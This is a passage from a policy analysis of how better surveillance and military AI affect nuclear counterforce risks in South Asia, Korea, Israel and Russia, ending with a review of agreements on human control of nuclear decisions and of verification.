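A radar image with one-metre resolution can show whether a launcher is at a known site. The newer drones can reach almost any part of Pakistan. One could circle over a storage complex, use moving-target radar to detect every vehicle that left, and then take a detailed image of each. Pakistan could send fighters or anti-aircraft missiles to protect the complex, but these might reveal its importance.

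B.S. Nagal, a retired general who once commanded India's nuclear forces, said a first strike would require surveillance that could find and track Pakistan's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather. Clary and Narang thought India could not yet do this. They expected India to need nuclear warheads for a counterforce strike, partly because its intelligence was too imprecise for conventional ones.

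### The objections

Rajagopalan, a professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, replied that most of the officials Clary and Narang quote had retired and were recommending a change, which they would hardly have needed to do if India had already changed its policy. Menon defends no first use in the same book, and he criticised Parrikar's remarks. The defence ministry immediately said that Parrikar had spoken only for himself, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi repeated the pledge in 2018.

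Rajagopalan offers other explanations for the technology. India brought forward the launch of the radar satellite RISAT-2 after the Mumbai attack to watch for militants. Defence scientists seek accurate missiles partly for prestige. Indian missile defences would protect only Delhi and perhaps one or two other cities, although nine Indian cities have more than five million people and another 52 have more than a million.

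Rajagopalan's best evidence is the size of India's arsenal. Pakistan then had 52 medium-range launchers and 50 short-range ones. Attacking all the medium-range launchers and half the short-range ones with two missiles each would take 154 missiles, and India would want at least 20 more to deter China. India had only 60 land-based missiles, 36 of them medium-range.

The yield of India's warheads may also be too low. Clary and Narang note continuing doubts about whether India's 1998 test of a thermonuclear weapon succeeded. A 10-kiloton warhead would destroy launchers over only about a fifth of the area that a 100-kiloton warhead would. A launcher could reach any point within 140 square kilometres in ten minutes, and covering that area would take about 40 10-kiloton warheads. India's entire stockpile of 190 warheads would cover only four or five launchers.

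These numbers would look less reassuring if India attacked before the launchers left their bases. As in Russia, hitting launchers in their garrisons would take far fewer warheads than hitting them after they disperse. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) think Pakistan may have only eight or nine missile garrisons, and they have seen launchers at some of them in commercial satellite images (*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*).

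Aircraft would be harder to target. Clary and Narang calculate that India might need nearly 100 warheads to destroy Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft once they had dispersed among its airfields. Pakistan also practises operating aircraft from motorways. Clary and Narang conclude that an Indian disarming strike would probably fail.

Rajagopalan has the better argument about India's declared policy, and India still lacks the forces for a disarming strike. But India's reason for launching a satellite matters little to Pakistan, because a satellite that can find a militant camp can also photograph a missile garrison. Pakistani planners have to consider what India could do if it changed its policy.

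India has since made part of its force readier to fire. Kristensen and Korda think it may have begun putting a few warheads on one submarine that patrols occasionally. This would make retaliation more certain without requiring India to find anything in Pakistan. They also describe India's longer-range missiles as increasingly aimed at China, which weakens the case that every improvement is a response to Pakistan.

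### Pakistan's "full spectrum" deterrence

Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It has a smaller army than India and wants India to fear that even a limited invasion could lead to nuclear war. Its government publishes no formal doctrine, so outsiders rely heavily on statements by Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who ran the nuclear programme and now advises the body that controls it. In May 2024 Kidwai said that Pakistan "does not have a No First Use policy".

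Pakistan calls its approach full spectrum deterrence. According to Kidwai, this means having weapons for battlefield, regional and strategic use, with ranges from zero to 2,750 kilometres, and being free to aim them at cities, military forces or nuclear weapons. The Nasr missile, at the short end, has a range of about 70 kilometres. Pakistan built it because it expected India, under its Cold Start doctrine, to send eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, across the border within two to four days.

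Better detection of Indian launchers would add little to Pakistan's threat against invading troops and cities, since a brigade is much easier to find than a hidden missile and cities don't move. Pakistan chose a range of 2,750 kilometres for its Shaheen-III missile so that it could reach the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might base weapons. Kidwai says there is "no place for India's strategic weapons to hide", but Pakistan would still have to locate the missiles to hit them. According to a review in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian security, Pakistan's surveillance from space is inadequate for a first strike on India's dispersed forces.

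Pakistan protects its own weapons by using mobile launchers and tunnels and by storing warheads in separate parts. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former head of its missile complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each warhead in three or four parts at different places and would assemble it only at the last moment. This makes theft and accidents less likely. But in a crisis, Pakistan would have to bring the parts together and then take the warheads to the launchers, and India might spot the convoys with drones. Keeping complete weapons on the move would be safer against India but would give militants inside Pakistan more chances to steal one.

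Pakistan is also moving part of its nuclear force to sea. It commissioned the first of eight Chinese-designed Hangor-class submarines in April 2026. The class could carry the Babur-3, a nuclear cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometres. No major Indian city is within that range of Pakistani waters, so the submarines would have to go closer to India to strike one, and the Indian navy could hunt them there.

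Pakistanis disagree about how well full spectrum deterrence works. India struck Pakistani bases with conventional missiles in May 2025 despite the nuclear threat. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) calls the promise of near-absolute security false, while a commentary in The Express Tribune (2026) argues that the policy has effectively countered Cold Start. Both could be right, because India used missiles, not the brigades that the Nasr was designed to stop.

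### Satellites and military AI in South Asia

India approved 52 more surveillance satellites in October 2024, at a cost of about $3 billion. Its space agency is to build 21 and private companies the other 31. A rocket failure in May 2025 destroyed EOS-09, a radar satellite that would have let India see through cloud. Pakistan relies on China, which launched three Earth-observation satellites for it in 2025. Both countries can also buy commercial images.

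More satellites would help India most in watching garrisons, tunnel entrances and airfields. If each of the 52 satellites passed over a garrison once a day, at even intervals, the gap between passes would be about 28 minutes, long enough for a launcher to travel nearly 19 kilometres. India would need drones to follow it after it left the garrison, and Pakistan's air defences would try to shoot them down.

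India and Pakistan are both adopting AI in their armed forces. India set up a Defence AI Council in 2019, and its officers have said the army used AI to combine intelligence reports during the fighting in 2025. Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020. These programmes mostly serve conventional war and counterterrorism, and India has not said that it uses AI to look for nuclear launchers. Software that finds tanks or militants' vehicles would need new training images to recognise a launcher for Pakistan's Shaheen missiles, but India has watched Pakistan's garrisons for decades and could probably supply some.

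Pakistan is likely to improve its own sensors in response to India's plan for joint military commands, according to CISS's *Monthly Perspective July 2026* (2026), a digest from a research centre in Islamabad. The centre worries that joint commands would let India strike faster and leave Pakistan less time to decide. With better sensors, Pakistan could detect an Indian offensive earlier, which might make its leaders less likely to panic. It could also use the sensors to choose targets for the Nasr.

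### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command over them and lists five conditions for using them:

1. An enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
2. An enemy has attacked the leadership or the nuclear command with any kind of weapon, or is about to.
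3. An enemy has made a deadly attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
4. North Korea needs nuclear weapons to stop a war from spreading or dragging on and to gain the initiative.
5. Some other catastrophe threatens the state or its people and leaves no alternative.

The fourth condition could cover almost any war that North Korea was losing. The law also rules out using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states unless they join a nuclear-armed state in attacking North Korea. This gives South Korea little reassurance because it is an ally of the United States.

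Another article of the law covers an attack that endangers the command system, in which case North Korea would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. The law does not specify who or what would launch it. The wording would fit a computer, as in popular accounts of Russia's Perimeter, or officers with orders to fire if they lost contact with Kim. Either arrangement could cause a nuclear launch if North Korea mistook a communications failure for an attack.

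North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in September 2023. At the end of that year, Kim told his forces to prepare to occupy all of South Korea if war broke out.

### South Korea's Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons but plans to attack North Korea's. Bowers and Hiim describe this strategy in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021). South Korea announced the first two parts in 2012. The first, called Kill Chain, is a plan to detect preparations for a missile attack and destroy the launchers before they fire. The second is missile defence, which would try to stop any missiles North Korea still launched. After a North Korean nuclear test in September 2016, South Korea added a plan to retaliate against the North's leaders and military headquarters.

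The United States promises to defend South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Bowers and Hiim think South Korea wants its own capability in case that promise fails, and note that the missiles it is buying would also shorten the time it would need to build a nuclear force. South Korea's five-year budget for the strategy rose from about $7 billion in the 2016–20 plan to nearly $28 billion in the 2020–24 plan, even under a president who was trying to reduce tensions.

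A conventional attack on a mobile launcher requires knowing its position almost exactly. If a South Korean missile takes five minutes to arrive and the launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of 35 square kilometres. Covering that area would take two or three 100-kiloton nuclear warheads, or more than 4,000 conventional warheads if one had to land within 50 metres of the launcher. South Korea therefore has to hit the launcher while it is parked or use a weapon that can follow it. Its air force showed the second method in a 2019 promotional video, in which an F-35 flies over North Korea undetected and drops a guided bomb on a missile that is about to launch.

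South Korea used to depend heavily on American satellites to find such targets. Between December 2023 and November 2025 it put five of its own reconnaissance satellites into orbit, one with optical and infrared cameras and four with radar. Together they can observe a given place in North Korea about every two hours. South Korea plans to add several dozen small satellites by about 2030, which would cut the interval to roughly 30 minutes.

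A launcher could move anywhere within an area of about 20,000 square kilometres, a sixth of North Korea, in two hours, or 1,257 square kilometres in 30 minutes. Even the larger constellation would therefore be better at showing that a launcher had left its tunnel than at guiding a missile to it. Following the launcher would take drones, aircraft or American help.

AI could save minutes in South Korea's Kill Chain. The country made AI central to its military modernisation in its 2023 plan, Defence Innovation 4.0. Software is probably most useful for detecting changes at known North Korean tunnels and garages in images from the South's new satellites, because an analyst could hardly check hundreds of sites every half hour without it.

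It is easier to identify a missile launcher than to tell whether its crew is preparing an attack. North Korea fired dozens of ballistic missiles in tests in 2022, and raising a missile for a test looks much the same from above as raising one for war. If South Korea had treated every raised missile as an attack, it would have started a war that year. Software can detect what the crew is doing, but South Korean leaders would have to use other evidence, such as intercepted orders or movements elsewhere, to judge why.

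### How the two plans feed each other

North Korea's law matches the South Korean strategy almost point by point. South Korea threatens to hit launchers before they fire, and the law says North Korea may use nuclear weapons if it thinks an attack on strategic targets is coming. Kim and his headquarters are also South Korean targets, and the law says North Korean forces will fire automatically if they are attacked. Each side could strike because it believed the other was about to, and better sensors would help only if they also showed when the other side was not preparing to attack.

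Before North Korea passed the law, Bowers and Hiim expected the country to let more officers decide on launches in order to survive an attack on its leaders, and warned that this would increase the risk of unauthorised or accidental use. They also argued that leaders who expected to die early in a war would have little reason to hold back.

North Korea has also made its missiles harder to target. It has introduced solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire without stopping to fuel them, and has launched others from a train and from under a reservoir. In August 2024 it displayed 250 new launchers for short-range missiles. If South Korea had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 250.

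North Korea has only about 60 nuclear warheads, too few for most of those launchers. But satellite images cannot show which missiles carry them, so South Korea would have to attack all the launchers. North Korea could interpret even an attack on conventional launchers as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

If North Korea were about to fire, South Korea might still save many lives by destroying most of the launchers, so Kill Chain makes sense as a way to limit damage in a war that has become unavoidable. It is much more dangerous as a plan for a crisis, because South Korea would have to judge North Korea's intentions correctly within minutes.

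### Israel's silence

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its leaders have said only that it will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East, without defining the word. In 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reached a private understanding, and the United States stopped pressing Israel about its programme on condition that Israel did not test or announce a weapon. This policy has helped Israel avoid a dispute with its main ally and has given its neighbours less reason to seek their own bombs.

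Outsiders infer the contents of Israel's nuclear arsenal from scattered evidence. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper photographs and a description of the work there. Kristensen and Korda believe Israel is modernising its Jericho ballistic missiles. In 2025 Israel sped up construction at Dimona without saying what it was building. The new facility might be a reactor to replace the one that has run since the early 1960s.

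The evidence about submarines is weaker. Israel's German-built Dolphin submarines have some unusually wide torpedo tubes that could launch a large cruise missile. Press reports described a test of such a missile in the Indian Ocean in 2000. The reported range was about 1,500 kilometres, roughly the distance from the eastern Mediterranean to Tehran. Israel has not confirmed the test or said that the submarines carry nuclear weapons.

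If Israel's Dolphin submarines carry nuclear weapons, Israel could retaliate even after losing its land bases, which matters greatly for such a small country. But because the Dolphins are not nuclear-powered, they eventually have to raise a mast and run their diesel engines to recharge their batteries, and an enemy's radar or sonar could then detect them. Iran has few ways to search for submarines in the Mediterranean, so for now the Dolphins are probably safer from detection than Israel's land-based missiles.

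Israel also says nothing about what it would attack with nuclear weapons or when. It might keep them only for retaliation against cities if the state were about to fall, or it might plan to use some against an enemy's missiles or buried weapons sites. With 90 warheads it could do a little of both. Its hunts for Iranian launchers show that it has the surveillance and the willingness to attack missile forces with conventional weapons, but not whether its nuclear plans include the same targets.

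Rivals therefore have to guess at Israel's nuclear doctrine, and ministers' remarks help little. In November 2023 Amichai Eliyahu, a junior member of the cabinet, suggested that a nuclear bomb on Gaza was an option. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings and called the remark detached from reality, but did not say what Israel's nuclear policy was. An enemy with good satellites could count the entrances at a suspected Jericho missile base and notice when vehicles left, but the pictures would not show whether the crews had orders to fire first, to fire on warning or to wait.

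## Conventional attacks on nuclear forces and pressure to launch early

A state can attack an enemy's nuclear weapons without using any of its own. Cruise missiles, guided bombs and small drones can wreck a mobile launcher or a parked bomber, but unlike a nuclear warhead they have to hit it almost exactly. Fast, AI-enabled targeting therefore adds more to a conventional attack than to a nuclear one. A conventional attack would also be much easier for a leader to order, because it would kill far fewer people and would not break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

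Armed forces are also adopting AI faster for conventional war than for nuclear missions. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis and planning, for which it used AI in Iran.

Nuclear doctrines are vaguest about conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Russia and the United States leave open the option of answering some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, and Chinese officials have hinted at the same in private. None of the three has said how many launchers it would have to lose before it used a nuclear weapon. An attacker who destroyed two launchers a day might never do enough on any one day to clearly call for a nuclear reply, but would destroy a force the size of China's 137 intercontinental launchers within ten weeks.

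### A hunt for conventional missiles that finds nuclear ones

An attacker may also hit nuclear forces without meaning to if they are mixed with non-nuclear forces or share bases, sensors or communications with them. This mixing is called entanglement.

Suppose that China attacks Taiwan and the United States intervenes. China fires DF-26 missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, at American ships and bases. American forces use software to search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for the launchers. China has about 300 launchers. Suppose that 60 carry nuclear warheads and that the software cannot distinguish them from the others. If the Americans destroy ten launchers at random, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one was nuclear-armed. If they destroy 150, they will destroy, on average, half of the nuclear-armed launchers.

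American commanders would see this as a successful defence of their ships, but Chinese leaders would have lost half of their regional nuclear missiles in a few days and would have to guess whether the Americans had intended that. The same search would probably also find China's intercontinental missile launchers, which are also long, heavy vehicles kept in tunnels. China could not be sure that the Americans would leave those alone.

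In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz notes that mixing nuclear and conventional command systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war. A strike on a headquarters that directs conventional missiles might also cut off nearby nuclear crews that share its communications. Beijing could take the loss of contact as the start of a disarming strike.

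China could reduce the danger by keeping its nuclear DF-26s in separate units at separate bases. But American analysts might then learn which launchers were nuclear, and the conventional ones would no longer serve as decoys. The United States could refrain from attacking any DF-26s, but that would leave China able to fire them at American ships.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's bomber bases with 117 small drones. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on cargo lorries. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Russian drivers parked the lorries near the bases without knowing what was inside. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control. The drones had only a short distance to fly, which gave air defences little time to react. Each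 drone cost $600 to $1,000. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft (Security Service of Ukraine, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*). American officials thought the number was about half that (The Moscow Times, *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes*, 2025). Two other counts rely on satellite images and video (The Insider, *Operation Spiderweb*; Liang, *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, 2025).

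| Source of the count | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 | "Most of them" |
| Other Ukrainian officials | 41 | At least 13 |
| United States | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| The Insider | Up to 23 | 15 |
| Liang | Not stated | 12 |

The best-supported figure for bombers is 11. Kristensen et al. and Liang both count seven Tu-95s, which are long-range nuclear bombers, and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Liang also counts a cargo plane, for a total of 12 aircraft. Commercial radar images taken two days after the attack show four of the Tu-95s destroyed at one base, according to Janes (2025).

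Seven Tu-95s were about 11 per cent of Russia's roughly 65 long-range nuclear bombers, compared with the 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers that Ukraine claimed. They were about 1 per cent of the 540 missiles and bombers that Russia declared in 2022 under the New START treaty. But Russia no longer makes the Tu-95. It builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven would take at least seven years, according to Starchak (2025) in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*.

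Accounts conflict about what AI did in Ukraine's drone attack on Russian nuclear bombers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes drones that found and struck their targets independently. CSIS's other analysis describes pilots outside Russia controlling the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks, with autopilot software to keep them steady when the signal lagged. According to that analysis, machine vision probably helped the pilots aim at fuel tanks and missile mounts, but there is no public confirmation that any drone attacked by itself. CEPA, an American policy institute, also found "no direct evidence" of machine vision in the final approach. Ukraine's security service said that some drones used AI to follow a planned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads went off automatically at the target. A drone could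 do both without being able to recognise a bomber.

If Ukraine did train software to recognise the aircraft, it had an advantage that hardly any state would have against an enemy's nuclear launchers. Its museums hold Soviet bombers of the same types, which its planners reportedly photographed from close up. The bombers it attacked were also parked in the open at known airfields, so the attack is poor evidence that AI can find mobile missiles.

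### Moscow's response

Russia's public reaction was muted. Its foreign ministry accused the West of helping Ukraine, and Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

CSIS considers that the attack met Russia's condition on actions against critical infrastructure. This is debatable, because the condition applies only if the loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation, and Starchak does not consider the loss of several Tu-95s critical to Russia's ability to retaliate. The condition on mass air attacks fits even less well, because it requires the attackers to cross Russia's border and these drones took off inside Russia. The wording of the conditions left Moscow free to decide whether the attack had met them.

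Russia has reacted more strongly when it believed Western governments were involved. After Ukraine hit Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister warned the United States of an "asymmetrical" response. That November, after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia, Russia launched a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. When Ukraine used its own drones to destroy Tu-22M3 bombers in 2023, Moscow issued only routine statements.

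Russia's restraint after Ukraine's 2025 drone raid is good evidence that losing a few nuclear bombers does not automatically lead to nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about how Russia would respond to an American attack on its mobile launchers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow the raid with a disarming strike. Russia had also been using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which Starchak thinks had made them conventional weapons in practice. The raid was also soon over, and a government has a reason to launch early only if it expects to lose more weapons by waiting.

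### India's strikes near Pakistani nuclear sites

A second case comes from the Arms Control Association, which warned in September 2026 that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, and stated that "India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan" (Arms Control Association).

That war began on 7 May 2025, when India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan. India was responding to a massacre of 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, for which Pakistan denied responsibility. Over the next few days India also struck Pakistani military bases, 11 of them according to the Indian outlet PTC News (2025).

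One of the two places relevant to the claim about nuclear infrastructure is the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the division that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, written soon after the war, called the Indian strike on the base "alleged" and reported that it particularly worried American officials. It did not report that India had hit the headquarters.

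The other is the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base, where Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear weapons underground. Pakistani media showed smoke rising from the hills, and an Australian analyst concluded that India had struck them, though former officers disagreed (Oneindia, *Did India Hit Pakistan's Nuclear Site At Kirana Hills?*). On 12 May, India's Air Marshal A.K. Bharti said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills", and claimed that India had not known of any nuclear installation there (The Wire).

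In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former defence chief, gave a different account, saying that India had not aimed at the hills but might have hit them by accident (The Week (2026)). India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive on it, to look for Pakistani radars around Sargodha. These drones can stay in the air for about two hours, and one that found no radar could have come down on the hills.

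The Association's statement therefore goes further than the evidence. India attacked air bases near nuclear sites, and one of its weapons may have hit a hill above a nuclear store. These accounts don't show that India chose a nuclear target or that AI selected one. A loitering munition is autonomous in a limited sense, but it can home in on a radar's signal without machine learning. The statement would be more accurate if "nuclear-related" included every airfield from which Pakistan might fly nuclear-armed aircraft, but that definition could cover most of Pakistan's main air bases.

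If Chauhan is right, the accident is a real example of entanglement, because a weapon seeking air-defence radars fell on a place where Pakistan may keep nuclear warheads. During the war Pakistani leaders had only India's flat denial, and the possible explanation came 15 months later.

Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had said in April that it would do so only if "there is a direct threat to our existence", and strikes on air bases fell well short of that. The war also ended after four days, following American efforts to stop it. India struck close to nuclear sites without provoking a nuclear reply, but Pakistan might have responded differently if the strikes had continued or if it had begun to lose warheads.

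### How fear of being found changes behaviour

A government that expects an enemy to find its launchers will probably disperse them earlier, before the enemy sends extra drones and satellites to watch the garrison gates.

But a state would also disperse its launchers if it were preparing to attack. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is about to strike, and is certain that it would disperse first. If the rival disperses in only one crisis out of 20 when it is not about to strike, seeing its launchers leave should raise the analyst's estimate to 29 per cent. If it disperses in four such crises out of five, the estimate should rise only to about 2.5 per cent. A country's first full dispersal of its missiles would therefore cause the most alarm. Frequent practice makes dispersal less alarming, though it also gives the enemy more chances to learn the routes.

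Even an enemy that recognized the dispersal as defensive might be tempted to attack while some launchers were still in their garages, because the opportunity would disappear within hours.

Governments can also put their forces on higher alert by fitting warheads to missiles, keeping crews at their posts and preparing bombers to take off, but this is hard to sustain. Starchak notes that keeping Russia's bombers constantly in the air would wear out the aircraft and their crews. Russia could instead keep some ready for immediate take-off, but Starchak thinks it has too few satellites and distant radars to warn them reliably.

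A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may plan to launch them on warning, before the attack lands. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. A similar judgement would be harder during a conventional war, when real missiles might be flying towards bases that held both nuclear and conventional weapons.

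Leaders who fear being killed or losing contact with their forces may also let others decide when to launch, despite the risk of unauthorised or accidental use. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances.

A government might also delegate the decision to launch to a machine to make its nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. They found some evidence that people took a nuclear threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out, although the results were inconsistent. A survey is also a weak guide to how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

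Over a longer period, a state can build or deploy more weapons. Now that New START has expired, Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Arming its bombers would take hours or days, loading its submarines months, and changing its land-based missiles several years. A larger force might make Russia less anxious in a crisis, because more of it would survive an attack. But it would also give the United States more to target, and so a reason to add warheads and sensors of its own.

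Russia's behaviour since June 2025 fits this pattern only partly, because it moved its bombers but put most of them in one place. Kristensen and colleagues found the large majority of its Tu-95s at Ukrainka, in the Far East, and 15min's *Rusija pirmą kartą į Tolimuosius Rytus perkėlė visus strateginius bombonešius* reports 47 strategic bombers there at once. Ukrainka's distance from Ukraine helps protect the bombers from drones, but gathering them there may make them more vulnerable to missiles, since one or two nuclear warheads could destroy every bomber on the airfield. Russia had few alternatives, as Starchak counts only four airfields suitable as permanent bases for these aircraft.

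### Confidence and risky uses of AI

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on nuclear risk depends mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons may accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed, but a state that trusts its second strike has little reason to. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

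Horowitz also writes that people often expect too much of a technology at first and stop looking for its mistakes. In one set of experiments, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when their training and other accurate instruments contradicted it. In a nuclear crisis, such overconfidence could lead a government to believe a false warning or that it had located all of an enemy's launchers. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, adds that a more capable AI might make fewer mistakes but be more persuasive when wrong.

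After some failures, people may trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred slow muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. A government that distrusted its software in this way might ignore it when it had correctly identified a warning as false. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do. Horowitz thinks that training can speed this up and that a little excess distrust may be useful when the software indicates a nuclear attack.

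People would struggle to gain enough experience with software for finding nuclear launchers, because they cannot test it under crisis conditions in peacetime. They could therefore stay overconfident in it much longer than in a tool they test every day.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, so the argument about confidence is mostly theoretical. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it had thousands of warheads, which suggests that a large arsenal does not always make leaders confident. Confidence can also change. If American software became much better at finding North Korean launchers, North Korea might automate more of its launch system, even if the United States kept AI out of its own nuclear command.

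### When better surveillance calms a crisis

Better surveillance could also make a government less afraid. Faster and more accurate warning would give leaders more time to think and help them recognise a false alarm. Regular images could show that a rival's launchers were in their garages, its bombers parked and its warheads in storage.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is preparing a nuclear attack, and that its own sensors would detect nine out of ten such preparations. If the sensors detect nothing unusual, the government should lower its estimate to about 1 per cent. But if they would detect only one in ten, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

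Surveillance is therefore most reassuring when an attack would require visible preparation. China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so an absence of convoys would be a fairly good sign that it was not about to attack. American and Russian silo missiles are ready to fire at all times, and submarines at sea are out of sight, so a satellite image showing no unusual activity reveals very little about whether either country is about to use these weapons.

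The same images may also frighten the state being watched, as Ellsberg believed they did in 1961, before Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. If better American surveillance led China to keep more of its warheads mounted on missiles, American analysts would lose one of their best signs that China was not preparing to attack.

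## Agreements that could limit the risk

Nuclear-armed states have begun to make promises about AI, but almost all of these promises concern the decision to launch, and none restricts using AI to find another state's weapons.

### Promises about the decision to launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. The White House readout also says that both leaders stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Only that sentence is broad enough to cover surveillance, and it is missing from the English-language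 account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation". The first description would cover choosing which launcher to bomb, but the second might not, and neither would stop software from searching for the launcher. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the text that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued together, does not mention AI.

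The United Nations General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command systems on 1 December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying so. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the votes on this and two related resolutions:

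| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Openness about activities in space | 173 | 3 | 1 | United States, Israel |

China must have abstained in the first vote, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained. Britain and France presumably objected to the Assembly's demands and not to the principle of human control, since the text they voted against took note of their own policy of human control.

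The United States supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. In 2025, however, its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

At their conference in April and May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty considered proposals that came closer to addressing surveillance, but dropped them. The first draft of their final document called for human control over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks of "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". It also mentioned a successor to New START and no first use. All of this was gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

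InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. But the United States, Britain and France had voted against similar language at the General Assembly five months earlier, so they probably did not try hard to keep it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The conference then failed to agree on any document, largely because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept. It was the third failure in a row, and the next conference is in 2031.

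### Counting launchers without exposing them

A treaty that limits missiles works only if each side can check how many the other has. This requires satellites and inspectors to observe the missiles, and the information they gather also helps anyone planning to attack them.

The United States and the Soviet Union first promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites, in the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences and SALT I agreement on long-range missiles. They also promised not to impede them by deliberate concealment. For a few years, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further by letting the United States ask, up to six times a year, to see the launchers at a Soviet base for long-range mobile missiles. The crews then had six hours to open the garage roofs and display the missiles to American satellites.

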